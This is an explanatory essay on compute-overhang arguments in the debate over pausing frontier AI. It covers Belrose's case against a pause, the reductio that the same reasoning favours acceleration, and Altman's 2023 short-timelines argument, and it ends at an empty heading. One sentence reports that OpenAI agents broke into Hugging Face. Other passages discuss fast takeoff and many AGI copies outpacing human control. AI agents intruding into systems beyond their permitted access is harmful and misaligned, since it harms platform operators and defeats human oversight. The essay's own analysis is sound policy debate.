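# The objection that compute overhang arguments would equally justify accelerating AI

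## What is a compute overhang, and why might a pause create one?

A compute overhang is computing power that developers could already use to make artificial intelligence (AI) more capable but do not yet use. The idea comes up mostly in debates over whether to pause, or deliberately stop, some or all work on the most advanced ("frontier") AI. Some people who fear advanced AI still oppose a pause because they expect unused computing power to pile up during it and progress to jump when it ends. Advocates of a pause reply that the same reasoning would also justify deliberately accelerating AI progress so that no computing power ever piles up, a policy that most safety researchers reject.

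### How models become more capable

Compute is the general word for chips and the software and infrastructure around them. Developers use it both to train AI models and to run them. Pre-training, the stage of training that uses the most compute, exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it to improve its predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. Running the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question, is called inference. Engineers measure the compute used in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps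 of arithmetic. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10^26 FLOP.

A model's capability depends on how much its developer spends on training, how much computing each dollar buys, and how good the developer's methods are. Data matters too, but overhang arguments rarely depend on it. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the cost of training frontier models grows about 3.5-fold a year. The money goes on more chips and longer runs. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the number of chips in a large run grows 1.69-fold a year and the length of the run 1.53-fold. Chip performance per dollar has also risen, by an average of 1.49-fold a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as a new generation of chips took over. Together, these trends have increased the compute used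 in frontier training runs about fivefold a year since 2020.

Algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets the same computing power produce a more capable model, is harder to measure. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed many models on one capability scale and related each model's score C to the operations F in its training run:

C = k · ln F + b

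Here b is the quality of the methods. With k at about 0.168 and b rising by about 0.297 a year, a year of better methods is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or roughly six. This estimate is very uncertain. An analysis of only the models with the best methods gives a higher central estimate of nine, with a range of 3 to 40. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, from a 2024 study.

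In this debate, "timelines" are estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches some high level of capability, often "transformative AI", meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of his book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Writers on pauses often use "fast takeoff" more loosely, for any abrupt leap in capability that leaves people little time to react.

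### Two meanings of one word

The overhang described by Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) in *Why We Need Friendly AI* does not require a pause. They imagined that computing power keeps doubling while the software for human-like intelligence proves very hard to write. By the time somebody writes it, the world has vast amounts of cheap hardware that can run it. The first human-level AI is then quickly copied across the existing machines, and the copies may soon outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times faster. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first powerful AIs are expensive and therefore rare.

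In Bostrom's sense, a compute overhang is a surplus of machines for running AI, and it arises because the software arrives late. The overhang in the pause debate is mainly a surplus of capacity for training AI, which builds up because a rule stops developers from training stronger models that they otherwise could. When the rule lapses, the immediate result is a model much stronger than the one before it. The two overhangs can occur together, since a data centre that trains a model can afterwards run many copies of it, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. If developers always trained the largest model they could afford, there would be no overhang in the pause sense, but there could still be an enormous one in Bostrom's sense if the first human-level system needed few chips to run.

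In practice, people use the term more loosely than this. *Taboo compute overhang*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes asking friends what the term meant and getting several answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post rejects this definition as useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. It suggests instead that an overhang exists to the extent that "the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up", which is close to the sense used in arguments about a pause. A commenter proposed splitting the idea at the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The "post-AGI" overhang would be how much more intelligence the first such system could get out of the same compute. On that definition, shorter timelines do imply a smaller overhang,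 and the commenter wondered whether Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had meant this when he used the term.

### The argument against a pause

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate on pausing AI. The best-known case against a pause came from the AI researcher Nora Belrose. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued, among other things, that research would move underground or abroad and that enforcing a worldwide ban could lead to tyranny. Her overhang argument does not depend on these claims. The version below includes a point about algorithms that other opponents of a pause usually add.

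1. AI capability depends on hardware and on software, and most pause proposals restrict only the software side. Governments would find chip development much harder to stop, because gamers, scientists and ordinary businesses all use the same kinds of chip.
2. Chips therefore keep getting cheaper during the pause. Belrose took the trend of 2006 to 2021, a doubling of performance per dollar every 2.5 years, which gives a factor of 16 after ten years and 256 after twenty. Methods keep improving as well, perhaps a little more slowly, since researchers have fewer large models to try them on.
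3. The pause ends, and probably not gently. Belrose assumed that some countries would stay outside it. As they catch up, pressure mounts inside the pausing countries to lift the ban quickly.
4. Developers can now use the whole backlog of improvements in their next training runs, and capability leaps.
5. Safety researchers lose the run of intermediate models. With gradual progress each system is only modestly stronger than the last, so people have time to see how it misbehaves, correct it, and use the well-tested older system to help check the newer one. After a leap they face a system far stronger than anything they have studied.

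Even a six-month pause, the length a widely signed open letter had requested that spring, would create a small overhang. Hardware would improve by the same amount with or without the pause, but after a pause, models would get the half-year of progress all at once. The pause would also give researchers more time for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Belrose thought this extra time had little value because researchers would spend it on models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Belrose thought they could already align such models fairly well. As a precedent, Belrose cited the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose models to experiment on and, in Belrose's view, produced theory that has aged badly.

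The argument depends heavily on the fifth step. Belrose attributed almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to fast takeoff, and held that even a somewhat abrupt future is significantly more dangerous than a smooth one. Pessimists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly agree, since they too regard having only one chance to get things right as the heart of the danger. But Belrose, unlike them, thinks takeoff will be slow if nobody interferes. On this view, capability should normally climb in modest steps because returns to computing power diminish, and a pause would spoil a tolerable default. A reader who expects a fast takeoff anyway has less to lose from step four.

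The longer a pause lasts, the larger the leap in capabilities when it ends. Governments that foresee this leap may prefer to extend the pause, which makes the eventual leap even larger.

### What three years would store up

Suppose governments ban training runs as large as today's largest for three years, but don't restrict chip development or research on methods. Before the ban, a developer spends $500 million on a run of 10^26 operations. Both are round numbers near those in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. When the ban ends, the developer spends another $500 million.

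At Epoch AI's rate, the same money now buys 1.49 × 1.49 × 1.49 ≈ 3.3 times as many operations. At the central rate of Ho and colleagues, better methods make each operation worth 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 old ones. The new run is therefore equivalent to using the old methods with about 715 times as many operations as the original run.

In the formula of Ho and colleagues, capability grows with the logarithm of compute, so the 715-fold increase adds about 1.1 units on their scale rather than making a model 715 times as capable. A normal year without a pause, in which compute grows fivefold and methods improve sixfold, adds about 0.57 units. The first equal-cost run after the ban would therefore deliver a little under two normal years of progress at once. Cheaper chips account for only about 0.2 of the 1.1 units and better methods for the rest, so "compute overhang" is a slightly misleading name for the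 stock in this example.

The calculation therefore depends most on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, which is least certain during a pause because many improvements yield large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new model design saves 10 per cent in a small run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains to changes of this kind, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Improvements that help equally at every size account for a factor of only 2.6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts this to about 9 per cent a year from 2012 to 2023. The same paper lists a mid-range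 estimate, based on 231 language models, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Where the rate comes from | Equal-cost run after three years, in old-style compute |
|---|---|---|
| none | methods frozen along with large runs | 3.3 times |
| 1.09-fold | only gains that do not depend on scale (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*) | 4.3 times |
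| 2-fold | low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 26 times |
| 2.7-fold | halving every 8.4 months (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*) | 65 times |
| 6-fold | central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 715 times |

The hardware figure also assumes that chips keep improving at the recent pace while a pause bars their most demanding customers from using them for the largest runs. Over three years, Belrose's older trend gives a factor of 2.3, while Epoch AI's gives 3.3.

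The size of the overhang also depends on what the rule forbids. The example compares the new run with the last model before the ban, as if nothing happened in between. But if runs up to a hundredth of the old maximum stay legal, and methods improve sixfold a year, a legal run matches the old frontier after about two and a half years. Part of the gain then arrives during the pause, and the jump at the end is smaller. A limit could instead apply to the model itself. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and hold at each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit would restrict better pretraining methods as well as bigger runs, so unused gains from both would build up during the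 pause. It would not restrict gains from later training, because pretraining loss does not depend on that stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

The example also holds the budget at $500 million. If developers were instead ready after the pause to spend what the trend would have reached by then, about 43 times as much, their first training runs would be roughly as large as they would have been without a pause. This faster-than-normal progress back towards the old path is called catch-up growth, and whether it happens is an empirical question.

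Finally, the calculation assumes that the ban ends in a single day. Belrose conceded that a gradual exit would shrink the jump but said it would not eliminate it, and the arithmetic supports this. If governments released three years of stored hardware gains evenly over the following three years, the amount of training compute a dollar could legally buy would grow about 2.2-fold a year, compared with 1.49-fold if nobody had paused.

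## What exactly does the objection say?

If Belrose is right about overhangs, slowing AI progress helps safety by giving researchers more time and hurts it by enlarging the overhang. Speeding up progress should then have the opposite effects. Anyone who opposes a pause because they think the overhang matters more than the extra time therefore seems to have a reason to want faster AI development, which most safety researchers reject.

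Philosophers call this kind of argument a reductio ad absurdum. It starts from an opponent's claim, derives something the opponent cannot accept, and concludes that the claim was wrong. Written out, the objection runs:

1. Slowing AI progress does more harm than good, because the harm from a larger overhang exceeds the benefit of extra time.
2. If that is true, speeding AI progress up does more good than harm, because the benefit of a smaller overhang exceeds the cost of lost time.
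3. Speeding AI progress up does not do more good than harm.
4. So the first premise is false, or its defenders must explain why the second is.

Let B be the benefit of the time gained by slowing progress a little, and H the harm from the overhang that the same slowdown creates. Slowing does harm on balance when H is greater than B. If speeding up by the same amount reverses both effects, it does harm equal to B and good equal to H, so it does good on balance under the same condition.

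Any two of the three premises can be true together, but not all three. An opponent of a pause therefore has three options: stop claiming that a pause does harm on balance, accept that AI should go faster, or deny that slowing down and speeding up have opposite effects. The assumption that they do is most plausible for small changes of pace. A three-year ban on large training runs is a large change with no obvious opposite.

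### Who argues this way

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the overhang argument on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), under the heading *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*. They use "overhang" in Bostrom's sense, a surplus of machines for running AI. The argument for racing was that if the smartest AIs always needed nearly all the world's hardware, no single breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of very fast ones. They call racing on these grounds "suicidal" because nobody is close to solving alignment. They defend the third premise in the scheme above with two separate arguments.

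Their first reason is that intelligence probably has threshold effects. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual by human standards but quick by evolutionary ones, and industrialisation was quicker still. Other animals had no time to adapt to either. Similarly, an AI that uses much of the world's computing power might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster AIs could soon follow. There is plenty of room for such improvements, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb. And if training needs more hardware than running a model, racing would still leave an overhang, because the same hardware could then run many copies of the new model.

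The other ground is that alignment needs work that more AI does not supply. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold that nobody knows how to grow one that reliably cares about what its designers want. Growing more systems sooner does not fix this. They refer readers to Soares's older writing on serial effort, where each step must wait for the one before.

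*A note about differential technological development* illustrates the point with invented numbers. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four lines of work that each take 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If AGI is only 24 years away, those four lines of work cannot finish, however many people join. In this model, losing a year early does as much harm as losing a year late, which believers in the overhang argument deny.

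These two grounds will persuade only some readers. Someone who expects abrupt thresholds has little reason to think that racing would make progress smooth, or to fear that a pause would make it less smooth. But Belrose, who expects gradual progress and values experiments on strong models, would reject both. The reductio requires fewer assumptions, since it works on anyone who opposes racing, whatever their reason.

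Conjecture, an AI safety company, comes closer to stating the reductio in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). The piece criticises the idea that researchers should draw as many capabilities as possible out of existing models so that no overhang surprises people later. One of its examples of this reasoning is a researcher's argument against slowing AI down because doing so would increase overhangs. Conjecture thus treats the case against slowing down and the case for speeding up as one argument, which is what the second premise assumes.

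Conjecture also defends the third premise, arguing that nobody can clearly separate using up an overhang from discovering new capabilities. For a few years, hardly anyone outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Once the technique became public, laboratories trained models to use it and the models became significantly more capable, so closing the overhang was itself a step towards more powerful AI. In the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a researcher who had worked on alignment at DeepMind questioned whether the delay in the technique becoming public had slowed progress as drastically as Conjecture claimed.

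The third premise seems to be popular among safety researchers. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that "don't actively speed up AI progress" was a popular position among people worried about extinction from AI, while actively slowing it down was not. She added that this was one person's view of a large community. Such views also shift. In August 2026, *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* described researchers' optimism fading after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its author, who had favoured a pause, came away from a long conversation on the subject warier of one. Both accounts are anecdotal, and a premise can be popular and false, but the third premise's popularity matters here because the objection is aimed at people who already hold it.

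Some of the best-known campaigners for a pause answer the overhang argument in another way. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, discussed it in The Inside View's 2024 interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. She called algorithmic progress the most serious technical objection to a pause, because limits on compute would have to keep tightening. But she doubted that the backlog would grow as large as critics fear, because data centres buy most of the chips and manufacturers would make fewer if orders fell. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* likewise calls Belrose's scenario a serious concern, doubts that it will happen, and supports pausing the relevant hardware improvements as well. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore grants that opposing a pause at least makes sense if you believe it would speed up capabilities.

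Elmore and PauseAI argue that H is small. If they are right, the first premise is false and the reductio is unnecessary. The reductio is meant for people who are still convinced that the overhang would be large.

### Harmful, or just less helpful?

People who bring up overhangs often don't make clear what they are claiming. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 LessWrong post, separates four claims: that a pause would do net harm because it creates an overhang, that the overhang would make a pause less helpful than it seems, that campaigning for a pause would be bad publicity, and that campaigners could put their effort to better use elsewhere. The last two are not about what happens after a pause. The first is a strong overhang claim and the second a weak one, and the reductio works only against the strong claim.

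Suppose that the extra time from a slowdown is worth 10 points of safety, on an arbitrary scale, and that speeding up by the same amount reverses every effect.

| Harm from the overhang | Net effect of slowing | Net effect of speeding up | Overhang claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | −10 | none |
| 4 | +6 | −6 | weak |
| 12 | −2 | +2 | strong |

A person who believes the weak claim should also believe that speeding up does less damage than it seems to, 6 points instead of 10. This isn't a problem for the weak claim, since 6 points of damage is still a good reason not to speed up. The DeepMind researcher who replied to Conjecture took a position of this kind. The researcher wrote that nobody in the debate thinks advancing capabilities is uniformly good. On this view, less time for alignment research is bad, and a smaller overhang is a benefit to weigh against it.

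Belrose made the strong claim in *AI pause will likely backfire*, predicting that an imperfect pause would probably create an overhang that raises the risk of catastrophe by more than the extra alignment research lowers it. An opponent who retreats to the weak claim can still use overhangs to argue against a pause. Suppose a pause also does political and economic harm worth 8 points. Without an overhang, the pause is still worth having, at 10 − 8 = 2. With an overhang that removes 4 points of benefit, it isn't, at 6 − 8 = −2. The overhang then changes the decision about pausing but gives nobody a reason to race, because speeding up would not bring a matching 8-point benefit. Belrose's own case doesn't rest on overhangs alone either, since it also warns about tyranny.

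*Against “argument from overhang risk”* divides the strong claim into two parts. Most progress on alignment must come from studying models that are close to superhuman, and the rebound after a pause must be so fast that, by the time AI reaches a given level of capability, researchers have learned less than they would have without the pause. In the post's example, capability rises from 0 to 10, either by one point in each period or by nothing for nine periods and then ten points at once. Preferring the steady climb because it gives researchers more time with strong models assumes that the danger begins at 10 and not at 7 or 2, that all ten points really would arrive in the last period, and that what people learn from safe models still holds for dangerous ones.

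Many people who hold the strong claim expect most of the useful alignment work to happen in the last couple of years before superhuman AI. If a rebound takes about as long as those years would have taken anyway, researchers lose none of that time. The loss would be large only if developers could work through the whole backlog within a year. According to the post, they probably couldn't, because a pause would also hold back the other inputs that progress depends on.

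One commenter thought the strong claim could stand without any of this. For a three-year pause, the commenter multiplied a 64-fold gain in hardware by an equal gain in algorithms and an 8-fold rise in spending to get a jump of roughly 32,000-fold. The commenter argued that a jump this large is dangerous in itself, even if researchers would not have learned much from the models in between. This second basis for the strong claim is still open to the reductio, because if sudden jumps are that dangerous, a faster pace that makes them smaller also looks attractive.

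### Who has more to prove?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* also argues that, although second-order effects sometimes outweigh first-order ones, people should assume they don't until somebody has looked closely at the particular case. The first-order effect of a pause is that dangerous AI arrives later, and the overhang is a second-order effect caused by that delay.

This rule of thumb is a sensible starting point. When cars become more fuel-efficient, people drive somewhat more, which usually cancels only part of the fuel saving. There are exceptions, and one looks a lot like an overhang. When foresters put out every small fire, dead wood accumulates, and the fires that eventually escape them are worse. A known mechanism and a long record of fires support that exception. Under the rule of thumb, the weak claim about overhang is the better guess until someone making the strong claim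 gives similar support for how fast the backlog grows and how quickly developers could use it.

Others place the burden of proof elsewhere. Belrose points out that governments do not pause most new technologies, so advocates of a moratorium should have to show that its benefits clearly exceed its costs. Conjecture wants an "overwhelming" case from anyone who speeds AI up in the name of safety, because capabilities research brings money and prestige, which makes arguments for it easier to find, and because a single group can go ahead without anyone else's agreement. The DeepMind researcher answered that alignment researchers' incentives mostly discourage capabilities research, since their peers expect them to work on safety and they dread contributing to a disaster. The researcher also wished that people would argue for their conclusions instead of raising the standard of proof for everyone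 else's. Grace says that slowing down a dangerous technology is good on most views of the world, while racing to build it is good on one elaborate theory and terrible if that theory is wrong.

A person can consistently ask for strong evidence both before governments stop an industry and before anybody deliberately speeds it up, because these are different decisions. But someone who asks for both and finds neither case strong enough is left with whatever pace AI development has now.

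### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) presents a well-known challenge to people in that position. Bostrom and Ord suspected that much of the opposition to proposals to raise human intelligence by safe medical means came from status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One study they cite asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it, and among those with a cheaper but much less reliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep that. In each group, fewer than 6 per cent wanted what the other group had.

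Bostrom and Ord test for the bias by asking opponents of higher intelligence whether lowering it would be good. Most would say no, and must then believe that human intelligence is already at about the best level. The reasoning, as quoted on LessWrong's page on the *Reversal test*, is that a quantity that can vary continuously has many possible values, and only a few of them can be better than all their neighbours. The actual value is unlikely to be one of those few, so anyone who thinks it is should give a reason.

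The pace of AI progress is a quantity of this kind. Someone who thinks that either a slower or a faster pace would be more dangerous believes that today's pace is about the safest possible. That would be quite a coincidence, since the pace results largely from companies competing for customers, investors and chips, and nobody set it with safety in mind.

The reductio and the reversal test are easy to confuse. *Reversal tests in argument and debate* recommends checking whether one's reasoning would also work in the other direction, but a commenter there pointed out that Bostrom and Ord meant something else by the name. The overhang objection checks reasoning by reversing one reason for opposing a pause, whereas Bostrom and Ord's test applies to a position, whatever the reasons behind it. Someone might oppose a pause because it would delay new medicines and oppose racing because it is unsafe.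 Neither reason has awkward implications when reversed, so the overhang objection does not apply to this person. Under the reversal test, they would still have to explain why the two considerations should balance at exactly the pace AI has today.

Bostrom and Ord say that preferring the status quo is sometimes justified and that people can often meet the reversal test's challenge. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that they missed one way to meet it and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. In the case of AI, a small overhang might be harmless and a large one dangerous, so that slowing down would do harm while speeding up would bring almost no benefit. The test cannot rule this out. It also doesn't show whether a better pace would be faster or slower, so a person who fails it has as much reason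 to consider racing as to consider a pause.

Not everyone who opposes a pause today wants to keep the current pace. Some would let AI advance to about human level and stop it there. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, reports that they think AI is not catastrophically dangerous before that point and that human-level AI will help with safety research. Dickens disagrees, partly because stopping will be harder once AI is worth so much money. But the reversal test barely applies to people who would stop at human level, because they already want a large change from the status quo.

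### What if racing really is safer?

A defender of the strong claim can accept the conclusion that speeding up is good for safety, and hold that most safety researchers are wrong about it. The reductio doesn't rule this out, because an unwelcome conclusion may still be true. Some people concerned about AI have argued for going faster.

Reasoning of this form can lead people to accept a surprising conclusion, as it did in forestry. If putting out small fires makes large ones worse, it seems to follow that foresters should start small fires on purpose. Foresters tested this absurd-sounding conclusion and accepted it, and setting small fires is standard practice in many forests.

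A commenter under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* described what the AI equivalent of a controlled burn would require. In this scenario, AGI is known for certain to be a fixed number of years away. Pressing a button would deliver half of the remaining research immediately, then nothing would happen for half of the remaining time, after which research would continue exactly as it would have done. This would not bring AGI any closer, and it would give safety researchers years with more advanced models. In the opposite case, closing the overhang is the only step left before AGI, and doing it early is plainly bad. The commenter thought that closing an overhang is obviously good only if somebody will almost certainly close it anyway, and if closing it early attracts no extra investment and leads to no further discoveries. Real acceleration seldom comes with such guarantees because,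 unlike a controlled burn, which uses up dead wood, an impressive new model tends to bring in more money and researchers.

So the reductio does not refute a committed accelerationist, which would take an argument about the facts. But it limits how confident everyone else can be in the strong claim. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that speeding up is not beneficial, and 80 per cent sure that slowing down and speeding up mirror each other. If the strong claim and the mirror assumption are both true, then speeding up is beneficial, so this person can give the two together at most a 10 per cent chance. The strong claim could also be true while the mirror assumption is false, which adds at most another 20 percentage points. This person can therefore be at most 30 per cent confident in the strong claim. Someone with the same view of speeding up but only 50 per cent sure of the mirror assumption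 can go as high as 60 per cent, and may reasonably still think that a pause would do more harm than good.

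## Who has accepted that faster development is safer?

In February 2023, seven months before Belrose argued against a pause, Sam Altman gave compute overhang as a reason to want powerful AI soon. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post on OpenAI's blog, he wrote that AGI could come soon or late and that the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. "Many of us", he wrote, think short timelines with a slow takeoff are the safest of the four combinations. Short timelines seemed to make coordination easier and "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang" more likely. A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

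Read strictly, the passage only ranks outcomes. A person could think early AGI is safest and still do nothing to hurry it. But OpenAI was already trying to build AGI, and a company that believes early AGI is safest has little reason to worry about moving too fast. In effect, Altman rejected the reductio's third premise, that speeding AI up does not do more good than harm.

Altman's plan was roughly to move fast early and slow down later. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also says that developers will probably need to slow down together at critical moments, and that the most advanced projects may at some point have to limit how fast the compute for new models grows. A few months later, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that developers could agree on a yearly limit to the growth of frontier capability. But OpenAI expected even a transition that started slowly to go "pretty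 quickly in the final stages", when extra time would be most useful.

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about what Altman meant by an overhang. One thought he meant that if everyone stopped working on AGI for ten years, hardware would improve so much that a small cluster or even a laptop could run it. Another was puzzled, because in 2023 developers could still increase their spending on training runs very quickly. If AGI came soon, developers would still be able to make much of that increase, which looks like a large overhang.

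### The case for short timelines

Altman made the argument in a single sentence. Later in 2023, two LessWrong writers who did not work at OpenAI and had no contact with its leaders tried to reconstruct the strongest case for it. Neither fully believed the case, but both thought it was stronger than they had expected.

They first claim that a gradual takeoff is safer than an abrupt one. Like Belrose, they want each generation of models to help align the next. They add that governments and the public would have time to react, and to coordinate once the danger is plain. They admit that a slow takeoff also gives more companies and countries time to build powerful models. They think short timelines partly offset this, because those now ahead would have less time to lose their lead.

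The second step is that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. One reason is that coordination would be easier. In 2023 only a handful of companies worked at the frontier, all of them Western, and most acknowledged that AI could be very dangerous. Training also needed so much compute that it was obvious who was doing it. These conditions might not last. The other reason is that the writers thought overhang was plausibly lower in 2023 than it would be later. A breakthrough in chip technology, a flood of new capital, or the lifting of regulation such as a ban on large training runs could suddenly raise the supply of compute.

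These two reasons are independent. Someone who wants AGI early only because a few relatively cautious companies lead the field would want it just as much if overhangs did not exist. The reductio does not work against this person, because they already favour speed for another reason.

A slower takeoff could still be a bad trade if it meant losing too much time beforehand, so the third step is the claim that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano shares this view and has put rough numbers on it. During takeoff, safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems. Legislators, who usually respond to problems after they appear, would have real systems to respond to. Ordinary people would have more chances to learn how to live with AI and protect themselves from it. If this is right, it can make sense to give up some months now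 for extra months during takeoff. A leading developer might even be right to use up all the available overhang, particularly if doing so brought AGI only a little closer or made takeoff much longer.

The argument's last step is that people can get through a slow takeoff that starts soon. Without this step, even the safest path could be hopeless. The writers suggested that leading developers could agree to slow down once a test revealed dangerous capabilities, and that this would gain enough time to solve alignment or negotiate a longer slowdown. AI could do much of the alignment research, because checking such research is easier than producing it and the work may need only fairly narrow systems. Language models might also be unusually easy to align, since they learn a great deal about human values from their training text. The writers said they understood this step least, as neither had technical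 expertise.

They also conceded that a late slow takeoff is better than an early one, because it is just as gradual and leaves more time to prepare. They argue for short timelines only because that better option may not be available. Their case therefore depends almost entirely on the second step, which is worded in a way that obscures the difference between correlation and cause. Slow takeoffs might be more common in worlds where AGI comes early without early AGI being what makes them slow. For example, if the technology happened to allow steady, easy progress, AGI would come early and takeoff would also be smooth. If the technology did not allow such progress, hurrying would bring AGI forward and leave takeoff as abrupt as before. A commenter similarly objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and that companies cannot simply choose it. One of the writers agreed, and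 added that developers probably have more direct control over timelines.

Another commenter defended acceleration as a gamble between two possible worlds, one where takeoff is fast whatever anyone does and alignment is very hard, and one where overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky. The first two rows below show the commenter's guesses at the odds of survival in each. The third row, whose numbers are also invented, adds a world where alignment is solvable but requires decades of work that nobody can speed up, as in Soares's example of 25-year lines of research.

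| World | Survival if companies accelerate | Survival if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, very hard alignment | 0% | 1% |
| Overhangs matter, tricky alignment | 50% | 5% |
| Solvable alignment that needs decades | 10% | 60% |

If only the first two worlds are possible and they are equally likely, accelerating gives an average of 25 per cent, against 3 per cent for not accelerating. Nearly everybody dies in the first world anyway, so acceleration can hardly make things worse there. If all three worlds are equally likely, accelerating gives 20 per cent and not accelerating gives 22. Accelerating therefore looks good mainly to people who have already ruled out the possibility that extra years would save them.

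### Altman's chips

In February 2024 newspapers reported that Altman was trying to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's production of chips. Soon afterwards, a post titled *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argued that these plans conflicted with his statement of a year earlier. If AGI should come soon because there is little spare hardware for it to use, then making much more hardware defeats the purpose. The post's author later commented that it had aged well, since OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same charge in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*. They call Altman's 2023 reason an "excuse" and say that the rush to build computing hardware showed it to be hollow.

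Others have replied on Altman's behalf. One commenter argued that new chips would make a slow takeoff more likely. On this view, any technology that people could develop but haven't, including an unbuilt chip factory, is a kind of overhang because the first AGI could exploit it. Advancing every technology would therefore leave less for AGI to exploit.

A second commenter answered with two thought experiments. If the next century of technical and economic progress all happened tonight, extremely powerful AGI would exist tomorrow and takeoff would have lasted a day, so speeding everything up does not always slow takeoff. If every human hibernated for 20 years and then carried on as before, AGI would come 20 years later, but takeoff would be exactly as fast. Faster progress can make takeoff slower only if some bottleneck stays in place while everything else advances towards it. Many people who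 find Altman's 2023 argument plausible think that the bottleneck is largely the number of chips in the world, so they should want to increase that number last. The first commenter conceded that the idea of an "everything overhang" had gone too far, but suggested that the $7 trillion was mostly aspiration and that whatever part of it happened would have happened anyway.

A third commenter, who worked on AI chips, distinguished idle chips from chips in use. In this commenter's example, investors ignore AI for 20 years while computing becomes 256 times cheaper, so that $7 trillion worth of today's compute costs about $27 billion. Whoever then tries to build AGI can use a huge stock of cheap hardware straight away. When chips instead go into AI clusters as they are made, developers see how each larger model behaves before they build the next. The commenter added that new AI chips are so specialised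 that a very different and more dangerous kind of AI might not run well on them. The second commenter was not persuaded, because a boom in specialised chips would still leave the world with more chips of every useful kind than no boom.

The disagreement arises partly because people use "overhang" in two senses. A busy chip is not part of an overhang in the pause sense, because developers are already using it to train or run the best models they can. But the same chip could later run copies of the first AGI, so it can easily be part of an overhang in Bostrom's sense. The charge against Altman is therefore strong if he was worried about a sudden population of AGIs, and weaker if he was worried only about a sudden jump in training runs.

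Yudkowsky and Soares see Altman as an example of how executives "latch onto whatever argument they think might fly" to excuse racing. The chip plans do suggest that overhang had little influence on his decisions. Altman had also shown a draft of the 2023 post to a critic, whose impression was that he reworded passages to allow for more points of view without engaging much with the main disagreements. But Altman may have changed his mind, or cared more about coordination than about overhang from the start.

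Yudkowsky and Soares accept that insincerity would not make the argument wrong, but say that such arguments fail on their merits. The suspicion of insincerity can also be unfair to other people. One supporter of the case for short timelines reported trying several times to explain it to effective altruists, who tended to think it was weak and assume motivated reasoning.

The chip dispute shows that the 2023 argument supports, at best, developing AI quickly on existing chips without trying to increase the supply. That policy is awkward for a company that needs more chips to train its next model, and OpenAI has not followed it. So even if the argument is sound, it cannot justify what OpenAI went on to do.

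### OpenAI's position in late 2026

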